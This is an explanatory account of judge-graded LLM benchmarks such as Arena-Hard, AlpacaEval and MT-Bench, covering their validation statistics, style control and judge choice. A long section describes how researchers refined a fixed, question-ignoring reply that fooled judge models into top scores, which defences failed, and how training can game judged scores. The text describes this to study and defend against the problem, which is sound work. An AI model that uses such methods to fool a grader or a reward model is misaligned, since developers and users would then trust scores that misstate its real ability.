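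The criteria still favour technical work. Raju, Jain and colleagues pointed out in *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) that the first version had few prompts on subjects such as law and medicine and none in languages other than English. Unlike MT-Bench, it also had no follow-up questions. A high Arena-Hard score is therefore mainly evidence of how well a model handles single, difficult requests in English.

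To test whether the criteria pick out useful prompts, LMSYS sampled 50 prompts at each score and had GPT-4 Turbo compare GPT-4's replies with those of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-4's win rate rose with the prompt score. The trend was similar when two other stronger models were compared with weaker ones, Claude 3 Sonnet with Haiku and Mistral Large with Mixtral.

This is good evidence that the selected prompts widen the gaps between models when GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, but weaker evidence that they would do so with human judges, because GPT-4 Turbo also helped to score the prompts. If it tends to prefer a certain kind of technical answer, it could have given higher scores to prompts that invite such answers and then to the models that give them. LMSYS acknowledged that the models used to select prompts might have biased the set.

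### Three measures of a good benchmark

A rank correlation ignores the uncertainty in a benchmark's ranking. It gives a pair of models with nearly equal scores the same weight as a pair 40 points apart. The researchers therefore proposed three other measures that use the bootstrap confidence intervals.

Separability is the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap. It does not measure whether the benchmark ranks the models correctly.

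Agreement with confidence adds that check. It covers only the pairs that the human votes separate. A pair scores +1 if the benchmark also separates it in the same order, −1 if the benchmark separates it in the opposite order, and 0 if the benchmark can't separate it. The result is the average score over these pairs.

The pair rank Brier score treats the benchmark as a forecaster. For models A and B, with average bootstrap scores m_A and m_B and standard deviations s_A and s_B, the forecast that A is better is

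p = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference measured in standard deviations into a probability. The penalty is (p − 1)² if people prefer A and p² if they prefer B, and the Brier score is the average penalty over all pairs. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose people clearly rank three models in the order A, B, C. The table shows three possible benchmark results. In each one, C scores 40 and all three models have the same margin of error.

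| Scores of A and B | Separability | Agreement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 62, B 58, each ±3 | 67% | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| A 58, B 62, each ±3 | 67% | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| A 58, B 62, each ±1 | 100% | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the first two rows, the intervals of A and B overlap, so the pair adds nothing to agreement whichever model is ahead. The Brier score still differs between these rows, because a four-point lead with these margins already amounts to a 97% forecast. In the last row, the benchmark is more precise but still wrong, so its separability rises to 100% while the other two measures get worse. High separability alone is therefore a poor argument for a benchmark.

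### Arena-Hard against MT-Bench and AlpacaEval

In April 2024, LMSYS compared the three benchmarks on 20 leading models that had both human votes and AlpacaEval results. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled.

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 22.6% | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| Agreement with confidence | 26.1% | 81.2% | 89.1% |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.913 | 0.908 | 0.941 |
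| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

MT-Bench put the models in nearly the right order but could rarely separate two models with confidence. AlpacaEval separated more than three times as many pairs, but its Brier score was worse than MT-Bench's because some of its confident predictions were wrong. Arena-Hard scored best on all four measures, though its lead over AlpacaEval is small and Arena-Hard's makers chose the measures.

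Arena-Hard separated slightly more pairs of models than Chatbot Arena, which separated 85.8%. A judge with steady biases also produces narrow confidence intervals, so this doesn't show that Arena-Hard is more accurate than the human votes. The Brier scores are more informative. A random sample of 20,000 human votes among the same 20 models scored 0.08 against the full human ranking, about the same as Arena-Hard's 0.07. By this measure, an Arena-Hard run costing about $25 per model predicted the human ranking roughly as well as 20,000 votes did.

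Arena-Hard did less well in an outside test on more closely matched models. Raju and colleagues compared ten highly rated models in July 2024, when Chatbot Arena had enough votes to separate every pair. Arena-Hard separated 80% of the pairs, and its agreement with Chatbot Arena was 75.5%. AlpacaEval scored lower, at 73% and 64%, while a new benchmark proposed by Raju and colleagues scored 84% on both measures.

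They also reported a Spearman correlation of only 0.187 for Arena-Hard, which can't be right if the other two figures are. Ten models form 45 pairs, so Arena-Hard separated 36 of them. An agreement of 75.5% means that it put 35 of those in the human order and reversed one. Even if it had also reversed the nine remaining pairs, there would be only ten reversals. With ten models, each reversal can add at most 10 to the sum of squared rank differences, so the sum could not exceed 100 and the correlation could not fall below 0.39. The drop in agreement is believable, since leading models are harder to order, but the reported correlation is probably a mistake.

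### Style control

In the later paper, Li and colleagues reported a Spearman correlation of 0.932 for the plain benchmark. The 98.6% in the paper's abstract, which people often quote as Arena-Hard's agreement with human preferences, applies only after a correction to both rankings.

The correction, style control, adds terms to the Bradley–Terry model. For a comparison between models A and B with strengths a and b, the formula becomes

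P(A beats B) = logistic(a − b + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃ + β₄z₄).

Each z measures how the two replies differ on one feature, and is zero when they match. The features are length and the use of markdown headers, bold text and lists. Each β measures how much the feature sways the verdict. A computer finds the strengths and β values that best explain all the verdicts. Converting the strengths alone back into a win rate then estimates how often the model would win if its replies matched the baseline's in style.

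For example, suppose a model's replies average 600 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and the baseline's average 400. The difference divided by the combined length is 200/1,000, or 0.2. If the β for length is 2, the extra length adds 0.4 to the model's log-odds of winning. A model that wins 55% of its comparisons has log-odds of about 0.2. Subtracting 0.4 to remove the effect of length leaves −0.2, or a win rate of about 45%.

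Style control resembles AlpacaEval's length control, but it also covers formatting, which swayed most of Soumik's judges more than length did. It estimates one set of β values for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates the effect of length separately for each. A shared estimate uses more data, and a single developer can't easily distort it by shortening the replies that were going to lose anyway, a trick that Dubois and colleagues had worried about. However, adding a model to the fit can change the scores of all the others. The correction also assumes that a given difference in style helps every model equally.

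Chatbot Arena can apply the same correction to its human votes, with β values that reflect how much length and formatting sway people. When Li and colleagues corrected both rankings, the correlation between them rose to 0.986. In a ranking of 20 models, a correlation of 0.932 means a typical model is about two places from its position in the human ranking, compared with about one place at 0.986.

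The rise suggests that GPT-4 Turbo and human voters differed mainly in how they responded to style and otherwise agreed closely. But the human ranking used for comparison also changed. The corrected version estimates how people would vote if all the replies looked alike, whereas chatbot users see the replies as they are. Predicting which model users will prefer therefore requires the uncorrected human ranking, against which the plain benchmark's figure was 0.932. Both figures also describe 2024 models, and a 2026 audit found a much lower correlation with human rankings.

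### Can developers still game length and formatting?

Before the correction, a model could raise its score by giving more detailed answers. When LMSYS told GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain things in as much detail as possible, its replies became 28% longer. Its score rose from 23.2 to 29.9 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and from 28.0 to 40.8 with Claude 3 Opus. Length alone does not explain these gains, because an instruction to be chatty also made the replies at least a tenth longer but moved the score by less than a point with either judge.

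Li and colleagues ran the main test of style control on Llama 3.1 70B. Asking the model for more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5 without style control, but gave it no advantage with style control. They concluded that developers could no longer use length and markdown to game the benchmark.

The test supports only the narrower conclusion that style control works well when a model is told to write in more detail. That instruction makes most replies longer by similar proportions, so the changes in length and formatting roughly fit the formula. Style control has at least three weaknesses that such a test can't reveal.

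The formula covers only the four features it measures. A reply can also sound more confident, flatter the user or describe its own merits without getting longer or adding headers. Tripathi and colleagues flipped judges' preferences using changes that included assertiveness and flattery.

A developer could also exploit the correction itself. Suppose the formula adds 0.4 to a model's log-odds because its replies are short, but the judge penalises them by only 0.2 because they lose little by being brief. The net gain of 0.2 would raise the model's win rate from 50% to 55%. Very terse replies might exploit this, and the Llama test looked only at the opposite change.

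Like AlpacaEval's length control, style control can remove wins that a reply earned with useful detail. So equal scores after the correction do not show that the two sets of Llama replies were equally good.

Models can also learn during training to exploit features that nobody has thought to measure. In 2026, a small model trained against a judge scored near the top of Arena-Hard even with style control.

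### How much the judge matters

All the validation figures so far were produced with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. When LMSYS had Claude 3 Opus judge the same replies, the benchmark did worse on every measure.

| | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Opus as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.7% |
| Agreement with confidence | 89.1% | 66.7% |
| Spearman's correlation | 0.942 | 0.770 |
| Brier score | 0.07 | 0.17 |

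With Claude as the judge, separability hardly changed, but agreement with people fell by more than 22 points. The benchmark therefore ranked models in the wrong order much more often, with almost the same statistical confidence.

Individual scores changed substantially when Claude replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Claude 3 Sonnet rose from 46.8 to 63.6, Yi-34B, an unrelated open model, rose from 23.1 to 46.6, and an older GPT-4 version fell from 37.9 to 30.6. Claude 3 Sonnet's gain looks like a judge favouring its own family, but Yi-34B gained even more.

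This is partly because Claude was more lenient. LMSYS read examples where the two judges disagreed and found that Claude rarely called one reply "significantly better". It sometimes missed small errors in code and maths, and tended to treat those it noticed as minor. GPT-4 Turbo marked replies down heavily for the same errors if they led to a wrong answer.

Because Arena-Hard counts a clear preference three times, leniency alone can more than double a weak model's score. If a model has 30 slight wins and 70 losses, and the judge rates every loss as clear, the losses count as 210 and the model scores 30 out of 240, or 12.5%. If the judge rates every loss as slight, the model scores 30%, even though the judge prefers the same replies in both cases. Leniency can't explain the fall of the older GPT-4, however, so the two judges must also have disagreed about which replies were better.

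Some of those disagreements had no right answer. On one coding question, Claude might choose the simpler program because a learner would understand it, while GPT-4 Turbo might choose the more practical one. LMSYS thought GPT-4 Turbo's choice was probably closer to the average user's preference. Overall, the two judges' verdicts were identical or one step apart on the five-step scale in 80% of cases.

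Random variation in the judge mattered far less than the choice of judge. When LMSYS had GPT-4 Turbo judge the same GPT-3.5 Turbo replies three times, the scores were 23.05, 22.93 and 22.75.

Li and colleagues later added Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B as judges. The rankings from GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini were closer to the human ranking than those from Claude and Llama. Combining the judgments of GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini produced a ranking that was closer still.

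Averaging two judges' scores can reduce errors that differ between them. If one judge overrates a model by six points and the other underrates it by four, the average is only one point too high. But if both overrate long replies by six points, the average does too. The ensemble result is therefore encouraging about errors that differ between judges, but it is little evidence about biases they share. The ensemble also combined the two judges that did best individually and was checked against the same kind of human ranking, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller on new models.

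### Version 2.0

LMSYS had promised frequent updates to keep prompts from leaking into training data and to stop developers from tuning their models to a fixed set. The only major update so far, version 2.0, came in spring 2025, a year after the first release. According to LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page, the last change to the dataset was on May 1, 2025, and researchers were still using this version in October 2026.

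The new version has 500 hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, which partly offset the first version's technical slant. Yorke counted 253 coding and 247 mathematics prompts in the hard set. The baseline for the hard prompts is o3-mini, a small OpenAI model that reasons before answering, and the baseline for creative writing is Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. They replace GPT-4-0314, which had become too weak to be a useful comparison.

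The Arena-Hard 2.0 documentation that Yorke examined names Gemini 2.5 as the official judge, with style control, and GPT-4.1 as an alternative, but the code uses GPT-4.1 unless the user changes it. Two developers can therefore report Arena-Hard 2.0 scores from different judges, and those scores may not be comparable.

Style control alone can make a large difference. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports scores for 28 existing models on each set, with and without style control. The table shows seven of the models.

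| Model | Hard, raw | Hard, style control | Creative, raw | Creative, style control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 80.8 | 86.8 | 89.3 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 70.1 | 55.9 | 88.8 | 85.2 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 67.9 | 81.2 | 66.7 | 79.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.9 | 60.6 | 67.6 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.7 | 48.5 | 85.9 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 27.4 | 22.8 | 47.2 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | 28.2 | 4.0 | 35.3 | 4.2 |

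Among the 28 models, Gemini 2.5 falls from second place to seventh on the hard prompts after the correction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's creative-writing score more than doubles. OpenThinker2-32B, an open reasoning model, drops from 19th place to last on both sets. The formula corrects only for length and markdown, so that model's replies must differ greatly from the baselines' in one or both. When replies differ this much, the corrected score depends heavily on the assumption that style helps every model equally. Neither the model's raw score of 28.2 nor its corrected score of 4.0 is very reliable.

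These figures also seem to show the side effect of fitting all models together. Yorke notes that Arena-Hard's published score for GPT-4.1 mini on the hard prompts is 48.6. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* reports 51.3, probably because its fit included two extra models with unusual replies.

The benchmark still separates the top models well. On the hard prompts with style control, the confidence intervals of the top five models do not overlap. In the middle of the ranking, six models score between 47.9 and 51.3, close to the baseline's fixed score of 50. Each score has a margin of roughly two points either way, so the order within that group means little.

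### Scores in 2026 model reports

Developers were still reporting Arena-Hard scores in 2026. For example, NVIDIA's April report on an open model for agentic tasks, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), gives the model a score of 73.9 on version 2.0, compared with 75.2 for Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3.5-122B and 90.3 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B.

In July, NVIDIA used the benchmark as LMSYS had intended, to choose between versions of a model. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) describes Audex, a text model that NVIDIA taught to handle speech and other sounds. The researchers trained it once in several stages and once in a single stage, then compared the two versions on a range of tests. The single-stage version scored higher on Arena-Hard, 61.4 to 59.4. But it failed almost completely at finding facts in very long documents, and the researchers chose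 the multi-stage version despite its lower Arena-Hard score.

Audex's developers used GPT-4.1 as the judge and left style control off so that their scores would be comparable with the official ones from other developers. That is sensible for one team, but if every developer does the same, the uncorrected score remains the standard. The style control that Li and colleagues built to protect against padding then goes unused in the reports where developers have most to gain from a high score.

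The best scores are now close to the maximum of 100. GPT-OSS-120B scores 90.3, which leaves less than ten points for all stronger models, and o3, from April 2025, had already reached 92.4 on creative writing with style control. Differences also shrink near the top of the scale. An increase in Bradley–Terry strength that raises a model from 50 to 73 would raise one at 90 only to 96. Two strong models that differ noticeably in direct comparison can therefore score within a few points of each other, about the width of their confidence intervals.

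Arena-Hard still separates smaller, lower-scoring models widely. Among the audio models that *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* compares with Audex, scores on version 2.0 run from 5.0 for Mistral's Voxtral Small to 55.1 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni. The obvious way to separate the strongest models is to use a stronger baseline, as AlpacaEval had already done in its second version. But the new scores would not be comparable with the old ones, which gives developers a reason to keep using the version they have.

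## October 2024: Replies that ignore the question reach top scores

In October 2024, researchers at Sea AI Lab in Singapore stress-tested AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench with a program that gave the same meaningless reply to every prompt. It matched or beat the best genuine models on all three. The cheat was obvious from the reply but not from the scores. The judges in that test are now outdated, and there appears to be no published rerun of the full test on newer ones.

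### One reply for every prompt

The program was a null model, which returns the same text whatever the user asks. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) assumed in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that human voters would never prefer such a reply to a real answer, which would make every win a mistake by the judge.

The experiment gave the cheater fewer advantages than a real one would have. It had to give the same reply to every prompt, and it could not see the benchmarks' prompts, although these are public. It could send the judge queries and see the results, but had no access to the judge's internal workings. GPT-4 Turbo was the judge on all three benchmarks.

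The researchers wrote a first version of the reply by hand, then refined it automatically using prompts from an unrelated public dataset. The table compares both versions' scores with the best scores recorded before October 1, 2024. AlpacaEval lists verified entries separately from community submissions.

| | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench, first turn |
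|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null model, hand-written reply | 76.8% | 59.5% | 67.2 | 7.75 |
| Null model, refined reply | 86.5% | 76.9% | 83.0 | 9.55 |
| Best verified model | 57.5% | 51.3% | 82.6 | 8.96 |
| Best community entry | 78.5% | 77.6% | – | – |

The null model's most striking result was on AlpacaEval, where it led the best verified model by 29 points after length control. On Arena-Hard it only tied with the best genuine model, since its confidence interval (81.9 to 84.5) overlaps almost entirely with that model's (80.7 to 84.6). The null model's interval was narrower because the judge made the same mistake on most prompts.

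The MT-Bench comparison is weaker because the 8.96 comes from a leaderboard that LMSYS published in June 2023, before GPT-4 Turbo existed, so both the judge and the competing models were older. Even so, 9.55 out of 10 is far too high for a reply that doesn't answer the question.

### Why self-praise failed

Zheng, Pang and colleagues first tried to persuade the judge with dozens of replies written by ChatGPT, which contained praise for their own accuracy and clarity or just a request to win. These replies won less than 1% of the time on AlpacaEval.

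These replies probably failed because the judge was still comparing them with a real answer from GPT-4 Turbo. Tripathi and colleagues found that assertive or flattering wording can change the judge's choice when two answers are close in quality, but a reply with no content is never close to a real answer. The reply that succeeded instead misled the judge about what it was comparing.

That makes this failure different from a judge's preference for long or formatted replies. Length control and style control adjust for that preference, but they depend on the judge having read the right replies.

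Three attack methods adapted from earlier research also failed, with length-controlled win rates of 0.0% to 0.6%. Simplified versions of the successful reply scored 16.9% and 38.8%. These partial successes are worrying because training that rewards every small gain can reach an exploit step by step.

### How length control helped the cheat

Length control raised the hand-written reply's win rate from 59.5% to 76.8% and the refined reply's from 76.9% to 86.5%. This moved the refined reply from just behind the best community entry to eight points ahead of it.

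Length control raised the null model's score because its reply was short, averaging 205 tokens on Arena-Hard against 662 for the best genuine model. A longer version of the reply would still not answer the question, but the regression used for length control can't account for that.

The formula makes the problem worse for a fixed reply. Because the reply's length never changes, all the variation in length that the regression relies on comes from the baseline. If the null model loses more often when the baseline's answer is long, the regression would attribute those losses to the null model's brevity and count some of them as wins.

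Style control could have the same effect on Arena-Hard. With the earlier example's 400-token baseline and β of 2 for length, a 205-token reply would gain about 0.64 in log-odds, which would raise a score of 83 to about 90.

### Why a high correlation gave no warning

Six months earlier, LMSYS had found Spearman correlations of 0.91 to 0.94 between these three benchmarks and the human ranking. Those figures came from 20 models that all tried to answer the questions, so they could not be used to predict how the judge would score a null model.

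A rank correlation would hide much of the damage even if it included the null model. Suppose a benchmark ranks 20 models exactly as people do, but puts a null model first when people would put it last. The null model is 20 places out and each of the others is one place out, so the sum of squared differences is 400 + 20, or 420, and Spearman's correlation falls from 1 to 0.73. With 38 genuine models, the number in AlpacaEval's own check, it would fall only to 0.85, which many developers would accept.

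### Results with other judges

The researchers repeated the AlpacaEval test with four open-weight judges. They refined the reply separately for each one, again without using the benchmark's prompts.

| Judge | Hand-written reply | Reply refined for that judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.8% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.4% | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.9% | 95.4% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 0.1% | 95.3% |
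| Mistral 7B | 0.7% | 99.9% |

All figures are length-controlled win rates. The hand-written reply worked only on GPT-4 Turbo, probably the strongest of the five judges. Zheng, Pang and colleagues suggest that the trick is less effective on the Llama models because they are worse at following instructions. Across several judges, it did tend to work better on those that followed instructions well.

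This explanation is plausible, but the test does not separate it from other explanations. The researchers designed the reply with GPT-4 in mind, so it may have suited that judge best. The larger and more capable of the two Llama models gave the hand-written reply fewer wins than the smaller one did.

The resistance disappeared once the researchers refined the reply for each judge. Llama 3 70B is a decent judge by the usual standard: it matched the majority of AlpacaEval's human annotators 68.8% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4. Yet it gave the null model a win rate of 95.1%, compared with 30.5% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered the questions. The null model's win rates may be higher with the Llama judges than with GPT-4 Turbo partly because the automatic refinement ran about 20 times longer on the Llama judges.

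Keeping the prompts secret would have offered little protection, because refining the reply on AlpacaEval's own prompts raised its win rate only from 95.4% to 99.8% with Llama 3 8B and from 95.1% to 99.4% with Llama 3 70B.

Using GPT-3.5 Turbo as a second judge would have exposed this cheat. Under that judge, the reply refined for GPT-4 Turbo won 0.4% of the time and the hand-written one won 13.5%. The researchers did not try to write a reply that fools several judges at once, so these results do not show that using two judges is safe.

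### The defences tested

One defence is to keep the judge's real instructions private and publish only a paraphrase. To test this, the researchers had ChatGPT reword AlpacaEval's instructions in four ways, refined the reply on the reworded versions, and then tried it on the official ones. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, the reply won 92.1% of the time, only three points less than one refined on the official instructions. The paraphrases changed the wording but kept the same layout, so the test gives little evidence about instructions whose layout is also secret.

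They tested the other defences on the hand-written reply, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Defence | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 59.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 76.8% | 59.5% |
| Reminder to put the first instruction first | 62.5% | 42.6% |
| Random changes to 20% of the text, by method | 0.0% to 28.9% | 0.0% to 16.8% |

A perplexity filter rejects text that a language model predicts poorly, which is often gibberish. The researchers used GPT-2, a small, old model, to measure perplexity over short stretches of text. They set the filter's limit at the highest value among the baseline's replies, so that it would reject none of them. Genuine replies vary widely, so this limit was high, and the hand-written reply passed. A stricter limit might have caught it, but would also have rejected some real answers.

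The reminder helped somewhat, but even with it the null model scored five points above the best verified model.

Randomly changing the text worked best against the cheat but also did the most harm to honest models. Two of the three methods cut the null model's win rate to almost zero, but changing as little as 1.25% of the text in GPT-4o's genuine replies did the same to GPT-4o's win rate. That test seems to have changed only GPT-4o's replies, not the baseline's. Changing both equally might be fairer, though the judge would then be grading corrupted text on both sides.

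A much simpler check would have been enough here, such as a script that rejects any submission giving the same reply to hundreds of different prompts. A person who opened the file would also notice at once. Neither check is complete, because a cheater could add the misleading text to real replies. In tests with open-weight judges, adding it to GPT-3.5's replies raised the win rate above 90%. A script that looks for duplicates would miss this, though a reader would still see the odd text at the end.

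### How AlpacaEval's maintainers responded

AlpacaEval's leaderboard now lists the null model. Lead author Xiaosen Zheng (xszheng2020) requested the listing in *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval* (2024). Yann Dubois, who had led the work on length control, responded for AlpacaEval and asked whether the researchers had tuned the null model's reply on the benchmark's prompts. Dubois said AlpacaEval would normally refuse such an entry, but saw some value in telling people about the problem.

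After the researchers explained that they had not used the prompts, Dubois accepted the entry on October 23, 2024, on the condition that its name include "(adversarial)" and that the fixed reply be kept on file where people could find it. This was a sensible way to publicise the weakness, but it depends on cheaters identifying themselves. The exchange did not change the judge, its instructions or the scoring.

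The old reply would probably fail with the newer judge in Arena-Hard 2.0, since it did so badly when GPT-3.5 was the judge. But the open-weight results suggest that changing the judge protects a benchmark only until someone refines a reply for the new judge.

### Newer judges

The closest thing to a rerun is a comparison in *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026), which tested a null-model attack on five newer judges using prompts from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. The attack raised the average score with all five, by 0.42 points with DeepSeek-R1, 0.74 with Llama 3.3 70B, 0.88 with Qwen3, 1.06 with o3-mini and 1.09 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges could still be influenced, but the study reports average gains rather than win rates against a baseline, so the results do not show whether a null model could still reach the top of a leaderboard.

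Judges that check answers for correctness vary in how easily they are fooled. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o accepted near-empty replies as correct up to 35% of the time, while graders trained to resist such replies accepted almost none. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), Deng, Farber and colleagues replaced students' science answers with fixed texts, and Qwen 2.5 72B rejected more than 90% of the replacements. That grader had a reference answer and a marking scheme, which a judge of open-ended chat lacks, and the researchers did not refine the texts by testing them on it.

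Subtler manipulation is probably the greater risk now, since a reader may not notice it. Yang and colleagues also tested ordinary style changes, such as tone and length, that were meant to leave a good answer's content intact. Their program used the judge's scores to find which changes worked, making 25 attempts per answer. It raised the score in more than 65% of cases, typically by one or two points on a nine-point scale, and increased scores more than the null-model attack did with every judge.

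Some of that gain may be luck, because keeping the best of 25 noisy scores would raise the result even if the edits did nothing. But luck can't explain all of it, because the program also beat a version that chose its edits at random and had just as many attempts. Style control left the scores almost unchanged, which suggests that the judges were responding to features of style that it doesn't measure. The gains were often specific to one judge, and many edited answers that fooled one judge failed to fool another.

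## 2024 to 2025: Training towards judged scores, and doubts about the human votes

Ordinary training, without any trick replies, can give a model an undeservedly high place on a judge-graded benchmark. In 2024, a standard method of tuning chatbots more than doubled one small model's Arena-Hard score while its knowledge scores fell slightly. In 2025, researchers more than doubled another model's win rate by adding Chatbot Arena conversations to its training data. They also questioned Chatbot Arena's ranking, which is based on human votes, in the same month that Meta took second place on it with a model that differed from the one it released.

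### Judged scores against tests with answers

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) examined whether a higher judged score means that a model knows more, follows instructions better or is safer. They began by comparing eight leading models on Arena-Hard, Chatbot Arena and two large collections of tests with known answers, HELM and LiveBench. They used Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line.

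| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| HELM and LiveBench | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

The answer-based tests agreed with each other, and the judge agreed fairly well with the voters, but the tests agreed less with the judge and voters. Because the human votes also followed the answer-based tests only loosely, the judge isn't the only cause of the gap. But eight models are too few for precise figures. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.51 would run from about −0.3 to 0.9.

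To see what influences the judge's verdicts, the researchers changed Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge compared replies on five criteria as well as overall. They measured how closely models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores, averaged over four judges. The correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.96 for completeness, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

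These figures don't prove that style determines the judge's overall preference. The same judge produced both that preference and the criterion scores, and an overall preference for a reply may have raised its style score. Correctness also correlated strongly with the overall score.

A second experiment is more convincing because it changed the replies. Feuer and colleagues made one type of change at a time to all of the best-scoring model's replies and had the judge score them again.

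| Change to every reply | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A score of 40 would fall to about 35 if every reply contained a factual error, but to less than 2 if the replies were sarcastic. Some of this is reasonable, since few users want a sarcastic assistant and heavy compression can make an explanation hard to follow. The researchers also used a small judge, GPT-4o mini, to save money, and a stronger one might catch more of the errors. Even so, an error in every reply should lower a model's score by far more than 13%.

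### Higher scores from ordinary tuning

Developers usually tune a chatbot in two stages. The model first learns to imitate example replies. In the second stage, preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of replies, one marked as better, and becomes more likely to write replies like that one.

Feuer and colleagues measured how the second stage changed three versions of Llama 3 8B, each trained on a different public dataset in the first stage. They used Arena-Hard and their own SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety and has about 152,000 questions.

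| First-stage dataset | Arena-Hard | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

Arena-Hard scores rose and knowledge fell in all three cases. The falls in knowledge were small but larger than the half-point margin of error. The changes in instruction following were within their margins of about 3.5 points. The clearest real benefit was a five-point gain in safety for the Magpie version.

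The researchers used a common method and a public dataset and did not cheat. The tuned replies may well have been more pleasant to read. But a developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would think the Magpie version was far better, when on the tests with answers it had become somewhat safer and slightly less knowledgeable. Reinforcement learning with a judge as the reward, which researchers tested in 2026, pushes a model towards the judge's preferences more directly.

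In the first stage, by contrast, larger datasets improved knowledge, instruction following and safety, and Arena-Hard was the only measure that didn't follow the trend. A developer who chose training data by Arena-Hard score could therefore reject the data that helped most on the other tests.

### Training on Arena conversations

Training data can favour a benchmark as much as the training method does. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model from the AI company Cohere, where most of the researchers worked. Each version had the same number of training steps, but conversations from Chatbot Arena made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. The rest came from Cohere's own mix of instructions, maths, code and multilingual tasks.

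They then compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard's 500 original prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, to see whether any gain carried over to a benchmark unrelated to the Arena.

| Share of Arena data | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26.4 percentage points, which the paper's abstract reports as a 112% gain over the starting figure. Most of the gain came from the first 30% of Arena data. The researchers did not tune any of the three training runs, so a developer who did could probably gain more.

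Singh and colleagues concluded from the flat MMLU scores that the gains were specific to the Arena and might reflect overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of a test rather than the ability it is meant to measure. That is possible, but MMLU scores can't settle it, because fine-tuning on conversations can make a chatbot more useful without teaching it new facts. The small set of conversations that more than doubled Vicuna-7B's MT-Bench score in 2023 barely changed its MMLU score. A better test would have people judge responses to open-ended requests from outside the Arena.

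Repeated prompts make overfitting more plausible, because a developer who has one month's prompts already has some of the next month's. Singh and colleagues examined about 197,000 prompts that the site had sent to Cohere's models. They found that 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% when near-duplicates were included.

Arena, the company that now runs Chatbot Arena, objected that the 112% figure is not evidence about its human ranking. The objection is correct, since the experiment used a fixed set of 500 prompts and a judge model, with no human votes. Singh and colleagues had treated Arena-Hard as a stand-in for the votes because of its published 98.6% correlation with them. But that correlation was measured on existing models, after style control, so it can't show how much voters would like a model whose training had just changed.

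But the objection weakens the case for Arena-Hard, which the same group built and promoted by citing that correlation. If doubling an Arena-Hard score isn't evidence that a model would do better with voters, developers can't rely on Arena-Hard to measure progress during training, which is its main use. Singh and colleagues kept the result in their NeurIPS slides and named Arena-Hard as the measure.

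### Private tests of many versions

The paper's other charges concern the votes. Singh and colleagues collected random battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who made them. They attributed 27 unreleased models to Meta and 10 to Google. These counts are approximate because models can be wrong about their origins. Developers privately received their unreleased models' scores and could choose which version to publish.

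Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good, because the winner was usually lucky. If each score has a random error with standard deviation σ, the highest of 20 scores is on average 1.87σ too high, and the highest of 50 is 2.25σ too high.

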